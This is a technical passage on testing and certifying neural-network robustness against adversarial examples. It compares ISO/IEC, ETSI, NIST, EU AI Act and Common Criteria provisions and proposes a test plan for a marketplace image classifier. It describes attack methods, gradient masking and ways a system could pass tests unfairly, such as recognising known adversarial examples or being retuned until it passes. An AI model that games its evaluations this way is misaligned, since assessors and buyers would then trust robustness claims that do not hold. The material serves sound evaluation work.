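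Other methods leave wider gaps. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression (2026)* compares certified distances with the distances at which an optimiser found a failure, for networks that predict numbers instead of classes. The failure distance was on average 3.4 times the certified distance, and usually between two and five times. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection (2026)* reports gaps of up to 30 points between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, and attributes them to using only 200 noisy copies. Part of that gap is an artefact of scoring, because accuracy under attack leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack, while certified accuracy counts them as failures. The adversarial examples were also made on a substitute model, so a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap by lowering accuracy under attack.

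For claims about every prompt a user might send to a large language model, testers have no comparable lower bound.

### Errors in the verifiers

A software bug can make a verifier certify a network that isn't robust. Zhou and colleagues used their hidden examples to test verifiers, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs of robustness for networks with known adversarial examples. Both tools relied on the same library, which wrongly treated the step between pooling windows as always equal to the window size. Comparing the two tools' results would not have revealed the error, just as comparing two attacks doesn't reveal adversarial examples that both miss. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

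In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once and NeuralSAT 94 times. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the next best tool proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, but this is weak support for ACT, because the set excludes images that PGD with 1,000 restarts could break. In 2023, the verifier Marabou also reported proofs for the entire vision transformer set, but they turned out to be unsound. This doesn't show that ACT is wrong, but proofs from a second verifier with independent code would be better evidence than more failed attacks.

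Verifiers can also find counterexamples that attacks miss. On 60 problems designed to hide counterexamples from PGD, a baseline tool whose only attack was PGD found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### The probability of failure under random changes

Some tests measure how often a network fails when the changes are random. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) defines this as the probability that an input drawn from a chosen distribution, such as the uniform distribution over inputs within ε of the original, makes the network violate a stated property.

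A tester can calculate the detection power of plain random sampling with the formula for restarts, where p is now the fraction of changes that cause a failure. After n samples without a failure, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. But finding very rare failures takes an enormous number of samples. Webb and colleagues tested a small collision-detection network on 500 properties, of which 172 could be violated. With ten billion random samples per property, they still found no violation for 8 of the 172.

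Their own method finds rare failures in stages. It draws 10,000 random inputs and keeps the tenth that come closest to failing. It then copies these and randomly alters the copies, rejecting any change that takes an input further from failure than the cutoff for that tenth, and repeats the selection. If ten rounds each keep a tenth and the last group all fail, the estimated probability of failure is 10^−10. The method found violations of all 172 properties, typically in about three seconds each, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

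A model can be easy to attack even if random noise has a very low probability of making it fail. An attacker can shift the earlier weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values by 10.5, so the attack always succeeds if the correct class leads by 1. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.007 at random, the probability of overturning that lead is below 10^−295. The probability under random changes is the relevant result for sensor noise.

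*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification (2019)* describes the probability of failure as more informative than verification, because it also measures how common failures are. That is true when failures are common enough to measure, but an estimate of zero doesn't rule out an adversarial example. Webb and colleagues say that their method may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods calls such approaches "not sound" and requires the assessor to set the acceptable probability before the test.

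### Where null results are useful

Null results are more informative when a tester compares two similar networks. If the same attack overstates the robustness of both by about the same amount, the difference between their scores is roughly right. Testing both on the same images also reduces sampling error. Suppose one network still classifies 560 of 1,000 images correctly under attack and the other 500, with 90 classified correctly only by the first and 30 only by the second. The six-point difference has a standard error of 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 if the tester had used separate samples. The comparison is unreliable if one network masks its gradients more than the other.

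A comparison of training methods also has to allow for chance differences between training runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds (2026)* surveyed 11 papers and found that certified robustness varied between runs by more than most of the improvements those papers reported. On MNIST, the standard deviation exceeded the largest improvement, which was 9.85 points. *CTBENCH* found a standard deviation of only 0.4 points over three runs for one method on CIFAR-10, so the spread depends heavily on the setup. This variation matters less for a conformity claim about one finished network, unless the developer retrains it.

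Regression testing, which checks whether an update has made a product worse, is another good use. The tester reruns the same attacks and the stored adversarial examples after each update. New failures by the network are conclusive evidence of a problem. An unchanged score is reasonable evidence that the update did no great harm, provided the update didn't weaken the attack. Rounding the network's weights to save memory, for example, could weaken the attack by disturbing the network's gradients. Repeating the planted-flaw test after such an update would help catch this.

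A null result can directly support a claim about a specific, limited attacker. For example, a tester may want to show that the Square attack with 5,000 queries breaks at most 1% of the images a product will receive. If a laboratory runs that attack on 1,000 randomly chosen images and breaks none, the true rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The tester doesn't need to estimate detection power, because the claim is about the attack itself. A claim about every attacker with 5,000 queries is much broader, since somebody may find a better way to use them.

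## What ISO/IEC, ETSI and NIST documents say about attack-based testing

An assessor who judges a product by its results under attack needs agreed rules on which attacks to run, how long to run them and what a pass means. ISO/IEC, ETSI and NIST have all published documents on testing AI systems, but none of them settles all three points. Only one published standard requires security testing, and it gives very little detail. Most of the detail is in documents that set no requirements.

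### Status and force

Standards bodies reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities, so a developer can ignore a sentence with "can" and still conform to the standard.

The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), in 2023, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. They kept it as a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Part 2 of the series covers proofs rather than attacks.

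Part 3 (DIS 24029-3) covers statistical methods, including tests with adversarial examples. The December 2025 text often uses "shall", but it is a draft. ISO/IEC closed the ballot on 28 April 2026 and still listed the draft at that stage in June. A draft that passes its ballot can go straight to publication, or to a final vote if the committee makes technical changes.

ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) is also a technical report. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) has more force because it is a European Standard. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Its use is still voluntary for companies.

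NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 is written in ordinary prose, so "should" has no formal weight there.

### Where attacks fit among the methods

ISO/IEC's technical report sorts methods of assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods apply mathematical measures to specified datasets and give reproducible results. Formal methods prove a property over a range of inputs. Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. They include field trials, a posteriori testing (judging outputs after the system produces them) and benchmarking.

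The overview of the ISO/IEC technical report gives adversarial examples as evidence that deep networks have built-in faults, which developers can only partly fix. Adversarial examples appear again in a list of test data features that can affect robustness. None of the report's headings is about adversarial attacks.

Attacks could belong to more than one of these groups. AutoAttack with its standard settings fits the description of a statistical method, while an expert's adaptive attack is closer to an empirical one. ISO/IEC says testers usually need both kinds of method, which is sound advice for attacks too.

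The technical report also describes a six-step workflow: state the robustness goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcome, interpret the results and decide whether the system met its objective. Planning produces a written testing protocol, which is a natural place to specify the attacks, the perturbation limit and the stopping rule. But under the written steps, the tester returns to an earlier stage only when the system misses its objective. The tester may then change the metrics or plan new tests, so a developer could keep revising the test until the system passes. The steps don't include a similar return after a pass, even though a broken attack also produces a pass.

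The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods covers adversarial robustness as one small part of a much wider subject. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, and most of its examples involve natural variation, such as background noise in speech or changes in lighting. A tester could therefore follow the draft and do extensive robustness testing without running an attack.

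### The attacks they name

According to a two-sentence subclause at the end of the draft, a tester can measure adversarial robustness by computing the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under a fixed maximum perturbation. The subclause lists FGSM, PGD and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis" as methods. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings, and the draft doesn't explain how it would produce an adversarial example.

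ETSI's technical report has a much longer list. It covers 20 techniques, 12 for testers with full knowledge of the model and eight for testers with none, and rates each one. Five of the ratings show how the scheme works:

| Attack | Computational efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | High | High | Low |
| PGD | Low | High | Medium |
| Carlini–Wagner | Low | Low | Very high |
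| FAB | High | Medium | Very high |
| Square | Medium | Low | Medium |

"Quality" here means how close the adversarial examples are to the original inputs. By these ratings FAB looks like the best choice of the five, but it did far worse than the best single attack on some of the models Croce and Hein tested. ETSI's table also has no column showing which attacks still work when a network masks its gradients.

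The ratings also conflict with ETSI's descriptions of the attacks. The table rates Square's query efficiency as low, while the text says it has "high query efficiency". A tester choosing attacks from the table might leave out Square, the only component of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients.

The ETSI text describes Auto-PGD, but the table omits it. The document doesn't mention AutoAttack, although its references include the paper that introduced both. ETSI also cites the guide by Carlini and colleagues, but only to say that one gradient-free attack is hard to tune. It leaves out the guide's checks for a failed attack, which would be far more useful to a tester.

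One advantage of a long list is that it includes attacks that rotate, shift or stretch an image as well as ones that change pixel values by small amounts. Real attackers may prefer such crude methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Of 4,600 samples the detector marked as uncertain, 100 were adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. The sample can't show how common optimised attacks are, because it excludes any attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless.

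### How long to attack

None of these documents sets a minimum number of steps, restarts or queries. The only limit in ISO/IEC's draft is the maximum perturbation, and the tester chooses its value.

The result can depend almost entirely on the choice of attack, which the draft leaves open. For instance, one defended CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 47% of images under PGD with 100 iterations and 99% under AutoAttack. If the developer had set a maximum failure rate of 50%, the network would pass a test with PGD and fail one with AutoAttack, although both tests would follow the draft.

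ETSI's technical report contains one formula for the number of iterations, which it attributes to an early study of iterative attacks:

iterations = the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25 × ε

When ε is measured in the intensity levels of an 8-bit image, the formula gives 10 iterations for a limit of 8, far fewer than the roughly 1,000 that Carlini and colleagues allow for at this limit. ETSI presents the formula as the study's choice, not as a recommendation, but testers would find no other figure to use.

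ISO/IEC's draft requires the tester to document and justify how they acquired the test data, including any algorithm that generated or transformed it. An attack automatically transforms test data, so an assessor could reasonably ask for its code and settings under this provision. The draft doesn't mention attack settings, though, and a developer could argue for a narrower reading.

ETSI warns that coverage metrics, such as neuron coverage, are not sufficient on their own for deciding when to stop testing. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate. It is the equivalent of code coverage in ordinary software testing, where a tester may stop after running a certain share of the program's code. However, test inputs can activate every neuron without including a single adversarial example.

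As an alternative, ETSI suggests stopping when a measure of adversarial robustness reaches a goal that the tester set before testing began. One such measure is the CLEVER score, which ETSI describes as a "lower boundary" on the size of change needed to alter the classification. The score is an estimate, and it can be far too high when gradients are masked. A tester who relies on it may therefore stop too early on networks with masked gradients, which most need another attack. ISO/IEC's draft is more careful and recommends such scores only for comparing models.

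Another of ETSI's stop criteria is local adversarial robustness, the largest distance from an input within which every other input gets the same label. The definition is sound, but establishing that distance requires a proof. ETSI acknowledges that a similar measure covering all valid inputs may be infeasible to compute for large networks.

Risk can also guide how much effort to spend on testing. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, another ETSI report, TR 103 910, covers robustness metrics and presents risk-based testing as particularly suitable for systems that use machine learning.

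### What counts as a pass

ISO/IEC's draft is strictest about thresholds. It requires the developer to set them before the assessment and justify them in the documentation, which stops anyone from choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the result. As a partial exception, a developer who sets no threshold at the start of the project must set one during development, taking into account a baseline measurement of the system's performance, and so may already know what figure the system can reach.

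If the measured drop in performance is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" for the property under test. A weaker adversarial attack causes a smaller drop, so a system can pass just because the attack was too weak. The draft does not require testers to check that the attack works.

The size of the drop is also a poor measure of how often the system is right. Suppose one network falls from 95% to 75% accuracy under attack and another from 60% to 45%. The second has the smaller drop, so by the draft's rule it is more robust, although it gives fewer correct answers with and without an attack. A network that always gives the same answer has a drop of zero. An assessor can avoid this problem by also setting a minimum accuracy under attack.

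The draft doesn't make it entirely clear whether this threshold rule applies to attacks. It lists adversarial testing as an example of measuring performance drops, but defines the drop as the difference in performance between data inside and outside the system's intended domain. Elsewhere it counts adversarial robustness as robustness inside the domain. Another rule in the draft, based on the share of tests that fail, would fit attack results better.

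One indicator in the draft could give networks a better score for gradient masking. ISO/IEC suggests that low entropy, which means high confidence, is a sign of higher robustness. Scaling up a network's logits lowers the entropy, but every adversarial example still works.

In ETSI's technical report, a test case passes if the tester detects no vulnerability. This is normal in software testing, where a pass applies to one test case and not to the whole product. The danger is that someone will report many passes as proof that a model is secure.

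ETSI warns testers to make sure that a system isn't designed to recognise the adversarial examples in a test and bypass its normal operation. The report doesn't explain how to check this, and another of its suggestions makes such cheating easier. ETSI considers it justifiable to build a database of adversarial examples, because those made for one model often fool others. A developer who obtains the database can train a system to recognise every example in it. The database can also be a weak test if its examples come from a model much less robust than the one being tested. A laboratory would do better to generate new examples for each product and use the stored ones as a supplement.

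### Adaptive and unforeseen attacks

NIST's taxonomy comes closest to recommending adaptive attacks. Vassilev and colleagues review work in which experts bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, several defences that masked gradients and the 13 defences that Tramèr's team studied. They repeat that team's advice to design attacks for each new defence instead of running only well-known ones. In their view, the only classes of defence that have proved resilient are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

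Vassilev and colleagues also argue that a defence is only as good as its performance against unforeseen attacks. They conclude that researchers who propose a defence should try to break it themselves, but acknowledge that this is often too difficult and time-consuming to do well. The advice is sensible but may not achieve much, as the 13 defences showed. ETSI's standard, by contrast, recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the system.

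Vassilev and colleagues also point out that defences are hard to compare, because results from different papers routinely rest on different assumptions and methods. They want researchers to measure robustness together with accuracy and other qualities, and to plot the trade-offs. If one defence is more robust and another more accurate, such a plot can't show which is better, but a developer who publishes it can't report only the favourable figure.

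Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that triggers it. A failed attack therefore shows only that the testers haven't found such a prompt. The result doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to find, which matters more in practice. CAISI's tests on a single agent showed that the difficulty can depend heavily on who is looking.

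Vassilev and colleagues still see value in attacking a model before release, because this can close off many routes of attack and make an attacker work harder. But they suggest that organisations may need protective measures beyond such testing, especially if they rely on a model when the stakes are high. This is the most useful guidance on failed attacks in any of the documents, though it gives no way to judge how much evidence of robustness a particular failure provides.

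### Testing duties in ETSI's standard

ETSI's standard is the only one of these documents that both requires security testing and is in force as a standard. The main provisions on testing are:

- Developers shall make sure that every model or system they release has gone through testing as part of a security assessment.
- System operators, the organisations that deploy a system, shall test it before deployment with the developers' support.
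- Developers and operators shall rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use.
- Both should use independent security testers.
- Developers should share their findings with operators.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again.

None of these provisions specifies an attack, a perturbation limit or a budget. An assessor can check that somebody ran a test but has little basis in the standard for rejecting a weak one, and a single run of FGSM might satisfy the wording.

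At the opposite extreme, another provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed and built to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Image classifiers cannot meet this requirement if it is read literally, since attacks still succeed against even the leading networks on RobustBench. ETSI almost certainly did not mean it literally, because the standard also says that some higher risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, and it lets operators take cost and their own risk tolerance into account. An assessor therefore has to ask the company which attacks its system is supposed to withstand, and how often.

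The standard doesn't refer to ETSI's own technical report on security testing, even as background. It lists data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of AI-specific attacks for threat modelling. Poisoning corrupts the training data, and the other two extract information about it. The list doesn't include adversarial examples, although the standard's definition of an adversarial attack covers them.

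More detail may come from TS 104 216, a separate ETSI document that the standard describes as guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. The standard lists it only as an informative reference, so conformity doesn't require using it. A January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov, a site that carries UK government announcements, described TS 104 216 as still in development and said that the UK would update its code of practice on AI cyber security to match ETSI's standard. ETSI has also announced TR 104 159, a report on generative AI that is meant to contain more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

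The documents also differ on retesting. ISO/IEC's draft requires any later re-evaluation to reproduce the original verification and validation. This makes results comparable over time, but a laboratory that only repeats its original attacks would miss any attacks discovered since. ETSI recommends a new testing process after a major update, which allows newer attacks to be included, but the recommendation doesn't apply when only the attacks have improved. A product in use for several years needs testing with both the original attacks, to detect changes in the model, and current ones, to find out how well it resists today's attackers.

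ISO/IEC's draft recommends checking the thresholds again when deployment changes a network's numerical precision. Vassilev and colleagues report that lowering the precision can make a model more vulnerable because it amplifies errors.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike the other documents. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Where appropriate, technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't set a perturbation limit or an acceptable attack success rate, and it doesn't explicitly require anyone to run attacks. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing for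 general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, but it doesn't specify a method.

High-risk systems don't have to comply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

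Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible for these standards, have divided the subject as Article 15 does, with accuracy and robustness in the draft prEN 18229-2 and cybersecurity in prEN 18282. Rules on adversarial examples would naturally belong in the cybersecurity standard, so an assessor who looks only under "robustness" might miss them.

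ETSI's standard doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the Act. It refers to the Act when it defines developers and operators, but it lacks the annex that a harmonised standard normally includes to match its provisions to the Act's articles. ISO/IEC's draft, even once published, would give that presumption only if the European bodies adopted it and the Commission cited it.

### The documents compared

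The table gives the position on each point that an assessor would need to settle before a test.

| Document | Attack named | Budget fixed | Adaptivity required | Interpretation of a null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021), background only | Adversarial examples, as a kind of test data | No, left to the testing protocol | No | No specific guidance in the workflow |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (2025), draft | FGSM and PGD, as options | No, only a maximum perturbation that the tester chooses | No | Robust, if the result is within the threshold |
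| ETSI TR 104 066 (2024), background only | 20 techniques, plus Auto-PGD in the text | No | No | The test case has passed |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (2025), voluntary standard | None | No | No, but it recommends independent testers | None given |
| NIST AI 100-2e2025 (2025), voluntary guidance | Many, as a survey of research | No | Recommended for new defences | Attacks may be harder, but there is no guarantee |
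| EU AI Act, Article 15, binding from December 2027 | Adversarial examples, as a threat | No | No | None given |

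## Writing a conformity requirement and test report

Existing standards and guidance do not specify the choice of attacks, the budget or the expert's role, so whoever writes a requirement for a product has to decide them. Security certifiers face a similar problem because no evaluator can show that a smartcard resists every possible attacker. They state how strong an attacker the product must resist and test it up to that level.

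### Attack potential in Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), rates each attack by its attack potential, the effort an attacker needs to find a weakness and exploit it. The evaluator scores five factors and adds the scores. The table shows some of the values.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
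| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, three months 10, over six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

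A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High.

The manual's example is a terminal that requires a numeric code of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no simple sequences. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 codes. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can try 60 codes an hour without locking the terminal. Finding the right one takes 2,513 tries on average, or about 42 hours. A layman can do this within a week using standard equipment and public information, so the manual gives the attack 1 point. The manual also describes access as easy, which should add another point. With either total, the product fails at every level.

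A product can claim resistance to attackers with Moderate potential only if no attack rated below 20 points succeeds against it. If the evaluator finds a successful attack rated 20 or more, the report lists it as a residual vulnerability, and it doesn't block the certificate.

The points are a convention. The manual describes them as "not mathematically proven" and allows them to be adjusted to the technology. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (2026), Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency repeat an earlier criticism that the manual is too generic, abstract and subjective. They also note that the score leaves out the damage an attack would do, which Common Criteria always assumes to be the maximum.

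### Spoofing tests for biometric systems

Biometric systems are the closest precedent for neural networks, because they also make mistakes without any attacker. The ISO/IEC 19989 series adapts Common Criteria to biometric products. Its part on spoofing, such as using a silicone finger to fool a fingerprint reader, covers minimum test sizes, maximum error rates and example calculations of attack potential (ISO/IEC, 2020). A companion standard on testing and reporting, 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2024), describes two kinds of test that a product has to pass, one after the other.

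The first is a functional test, which measures how often the system detects fakes from a standard toolbox. In the second, the evaluator may build any fake that the stated attack potential allows. A product can do well in the first test and still fail the whole evaluation if the evaluator finds a single "golden fake", one that works reliably.

Under 30107-3, the error rate for a stated attack potential is the rate for the most successful type of fake. If a fingerprint reader accepts 2% of silicone fingers, 1% of printouts and 15% of gelatine fingers, the figure is 15%, not the average of 6%. The per-input worst-case rule for images is stricter still, because it counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it.

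The standard also requires error rates for genuine users. In one of its examples, a system accepts no spoofs but rejects 65% of genuine users. With a different threshold, it rejects 1% of genuine users but accepts 41% of spoofs. A requirement for a classifier needs a minimum clean accuracy for the same reason. 30107-3 also states that the results give no information about untested types of attack.

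### How well the rating fits neural networks

The requirement has to define a break for the whole sample, for example as robust accuracy below 50%. It can't directly adopt the rule that a product fails if one attack succeeds repeatably, because even the best image classifiers fail on some images under attack, and every such failure is repeatable if the network is deterministic.

The points cause more trouble. Suppose an attack takes robust accuracy below the minimum. The table scores it in four made-up situations.

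| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack set, public weights | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3, Basic |
| Same attacks, weights known to a few employees | 0 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 14, Moderate |
| New expert attack, three weeks' work, rented computers, same secret weights | 4 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 25, Beyond High |
| Same expert attack, after someone publishes the code and the weights | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7, Basic |

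The first two rows describe the same network and the same attack, so the 11-point difference comes from how well the company guards a file. In the third row, the expert has broken the network, but the network would still pass at every level, with the attack listed as a residual vulnerability. A single leak then moves the attack from the top band to the bottom.

Smartcard evaluators know this problem. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), guidance shared among certifiers, scores the difficulty of finding an attack separately from that of carrying it out, because an attack becomes much easier to carry out once a script for it is online. But it then adds the two scores, so an attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat can still get a high difficulty score. In its slides, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure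 chips, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and ranks remote attacks well above physical ones for connected devices. A classifier that runs identically on a million phones is exposed to the same kind of scaling.

The five factors are still useful as a list of things to state. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) rates the ease of attacks on AI by time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access, and rates their impact separately. *RMF* (2024), which measures the risk from poisoned training data, concludes that no single value can represent an attacker's effort and that readers have to interpret four values individually. It makes sense to treat neural networks the same way, with a requirement that specifies each factor and the perturbation limit but gives no total.

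### Three ways to fix the strength of the attack

A requirement can specify a fixed list of attacks, a list that a named body keeps up to date, or a fixed amount of expert effort.

| Method | Repeatability | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list with versions and settings | High | Starts at once, and developers can tune to it |
| List updated by a named body | High within one edition | Between editions |
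| Fixed effort for free expert attack | Low | Slowly, since experts can adopt new methods |

Updated lists work for hardware. The smartcard guide went from version 3.1 in June 2020 to version 3.2.1 in February 2024, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since issued an edition for the EU's certification scheme. PSA Certified (2020), a security scheme for connected devices, published a new edition of its similar document in December 2025. Gaps of several years between editions would be far too long for attacks on neural networks. The nearest equivalent for these attacks is the AttackBench leaderboard, which Cinà and colleagues designed so that new attacks can be added without rerunning the old ones. The leaderboard changes continuously, so a requirement that cites it has to give a date. It also ranks only gradient-based attacks.

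Fixed effort also has a precedent. The European standard EN 17640, as described in iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), sets evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task so that an evaluation can run to a planned time. For neural networks, however, the amount of searching an expert can do in a day changes over time. Ten expert days in 2026, with AI agents that write attack code, probably allow much more searching than ten days in 2023, so results from the two years aren't comparable.

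A fixed set of attacks makes products comparable, an updated list keeps the tests current with published research, and time for expert testing covers weaknesses specific to one defence. The plan below uses all three.

### A test plan for an image classifier

Suppose an online marketplace sorts sellers' photographs into 20 categories, and a seller might alter a photograph to get it into the wrong one. The sorting system recompresses each upload as a JPEG and passes it to an adversarially trained network. All the numbers in this plan are illustrative.

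| Item | What the requirement fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 50% of photographs keep their correct label under the attacks in this plan, with an L∞ limit of 4/255 on the uploaded file. Clean accuracy is at least 80%. |
| Access | Weights, code, a description of every defence, and a switch to turn each one off |
| Defences in scope | JPEG compression and adversarial training, attacked together. Human moderators and account bans are out of scope. |
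| Sample | 2,000 photographs that the laboratory draws at random from recent uploads, plus 1,000 others for developing attacks |
| Minimum ensemble | All four AutoAttack components in a named version, with a smooth stand-in for JPEG compression on the backward pass; Square again with 20,000 queries; the three top L∞ attacks on AttackBench on the contract date |
| Convergence | Double iterations, then restarts, until two doublings in a row each gain less than 0.5 points |
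| Masking checks | The five checks for a failed attack, and a planted-flaw test with at least 95% success |
| Adaptive phase | Two experts with ten person-days each and 3,000 graphics-card hours in total |
| Acceptance | At least 1,038 of the 2,000 photographs survive every attack |

White-box access saves the laboratory the time it would need to steal the model, although it may seem to give the attacker too much. Smartcard evaluators have a similar shortcut in "open samples", which include samples with known secrets. ENISA's guide has a section on these samples and on how to rate attacks that evaluators developed with them.

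Before the contract, each expert must break at least eight of ten defences with known weaknesses. The experts work separately for the first five days, so they are less likely to miss the same flaws. They may use AI agents, and they log the agent's version and every failed attempt. Nobody knows how many person-days give a particular chance of finding a flaw, so the 20 days are a judgement about cost and risk.

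The laboratory tunes its attacks on the 1,000 development photographs, then runs them unchanged on the sample. The result estimates how the same attacks would do on other recent uploads. If exactly 50% of all such photographs would survive the attacks, the chance that 1,038 or more survive in a sample of 2,000 is just under 5%. The margin above 1,000 therefore protects against a lucky sample, but a better attack could still succeed on more photographs.

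The test has three possible verdicts. The product fails as soon as fewer than 1,038 photographs survive, and the laboratory can then stop testing. It passes if enough photographs survive and the attacks pass the convergence and masking checks. If enough survive but a check fails, the verdict is inconclusive, and the company can't make the claim until the laboratory has fixed the attack. Without this third verdict, a product could pass because an attack was broken. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) likewise says that extra tests of whether white-box attacks were applied correctly are of "paramount importance".

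A passing result might look like this, with each row counting only photographs that survived everything above it:

| Stage | Survivors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,640 | 82.0% |
| AutoAttack | 1,150 | 57.5% |
| Other automated attacks | 1,126 | 56.3% |
| Attacks withheld from the developer | 1,118 | 55.9% |
| Expert attacks | 1,096 | 54.8% |

### The test report and the wording of the claim

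Common Criteria calls for test records detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat the tests and get an equivalent result. For adversarial tests, that means recording the library versions, settings, random seeds and a checksum of the model, and saving the adversarial photographs as ordinary image files so that a second laboratory can run them through the complete product.

The report should also list what the testers found outside the claim, similar to a list of residual vulnerabilities. Swedish certifiers limit this duty to the next level up, according to guidance from FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency. For the marketplace, a reasonable equivalent is to report the result at 8/255 and any rotation or crop that fooled the network.

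Compare two ways of reporting the result. A company might write:

> Our classifier is robust to adversarial attacks.

No test could support this sentence, because it names no attacker and no limit. The test above supports a longer one:

> Version 3.2 correctly classified 1,096 of 2,000 randomly chosen marketplace photographs (54.8%) after every attack in the test plan. The attacks changed no pixel value by more than 4/255. The testers had the weights and code, and spent 20 expert days and 3,000 graphics-card hours. Testing ended on 30 November 2026. A stronger attack could lower the figure. The test did not cover cropping, rotation or other larger changes.

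The last sentence matters to a buyer. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* notes that a reasonable attacker will probably choose an easier attack that avoids the AI system altogether, if it achieves the same goal. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, similarly criticize existing evaluations for concentrating on technical robustness and overlooking how and where a system is deployed. A seller who can get an item put in the wrong category by photographing it from behind does not need a gradient-based attack.

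### Retuning, withheld attacks and independence

A developer whose product fails can fairly fix it and try again. The laboratory should draw a new sample of photographs for every attempt, because the developer could tune the network to photographs that are reused. Even with new samples, a product whose true survival rate is exactly 50% has nearly a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so the report should give the number of earlier attempts, including those at other laboratories.

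Withholding some attacks makes it harder for the developer to tune the network to the test. Common Criteria advises evaluators not to tell the developer in advance exactly which evidence they will sample, and 30107-3 calls for a test crew that the developer doesn't know beforehand. In the marketplace example, the withheld attacks broke only eight more photographs. If they had broken 300, it would have meant that the developer had probably tuned the network to the published list.

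Secret attacks are harder to challenge, though. The laboratory can deposit a sealed copy of the attacks with the certification body before testing, then give it to the developer with the adversarial examples after the verdict. This lets the developer dispute invalid examples, but once the attacks are disclosed, the laboratory needs new secret ones for the next product.

The developer usually pays for the test, so a lenient laboratory may attract more business. Under Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates the product and a separate certification body issues the certificate. A requirement for neural networks could go further and let the certification body choose the laboratory. It could also require a second laboratory to repeat the fixed part of the test on a few products each year, and require a second expert when the margin is small.

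### When to test again

Common Criteria certificates typically last five years, but Malacario and colleagues stress that each one covers only a specific version in a specific configuration. Five years is too long for a claim about attacks on a neural network, given that AutoAttack itself is only six years old. For the marketplace classifier, a claim might last 12 months unless one of these events comes first:

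| Event | What the laboratory repeats |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning | The whole plan, with a shorter expert phase if the defence is the same |
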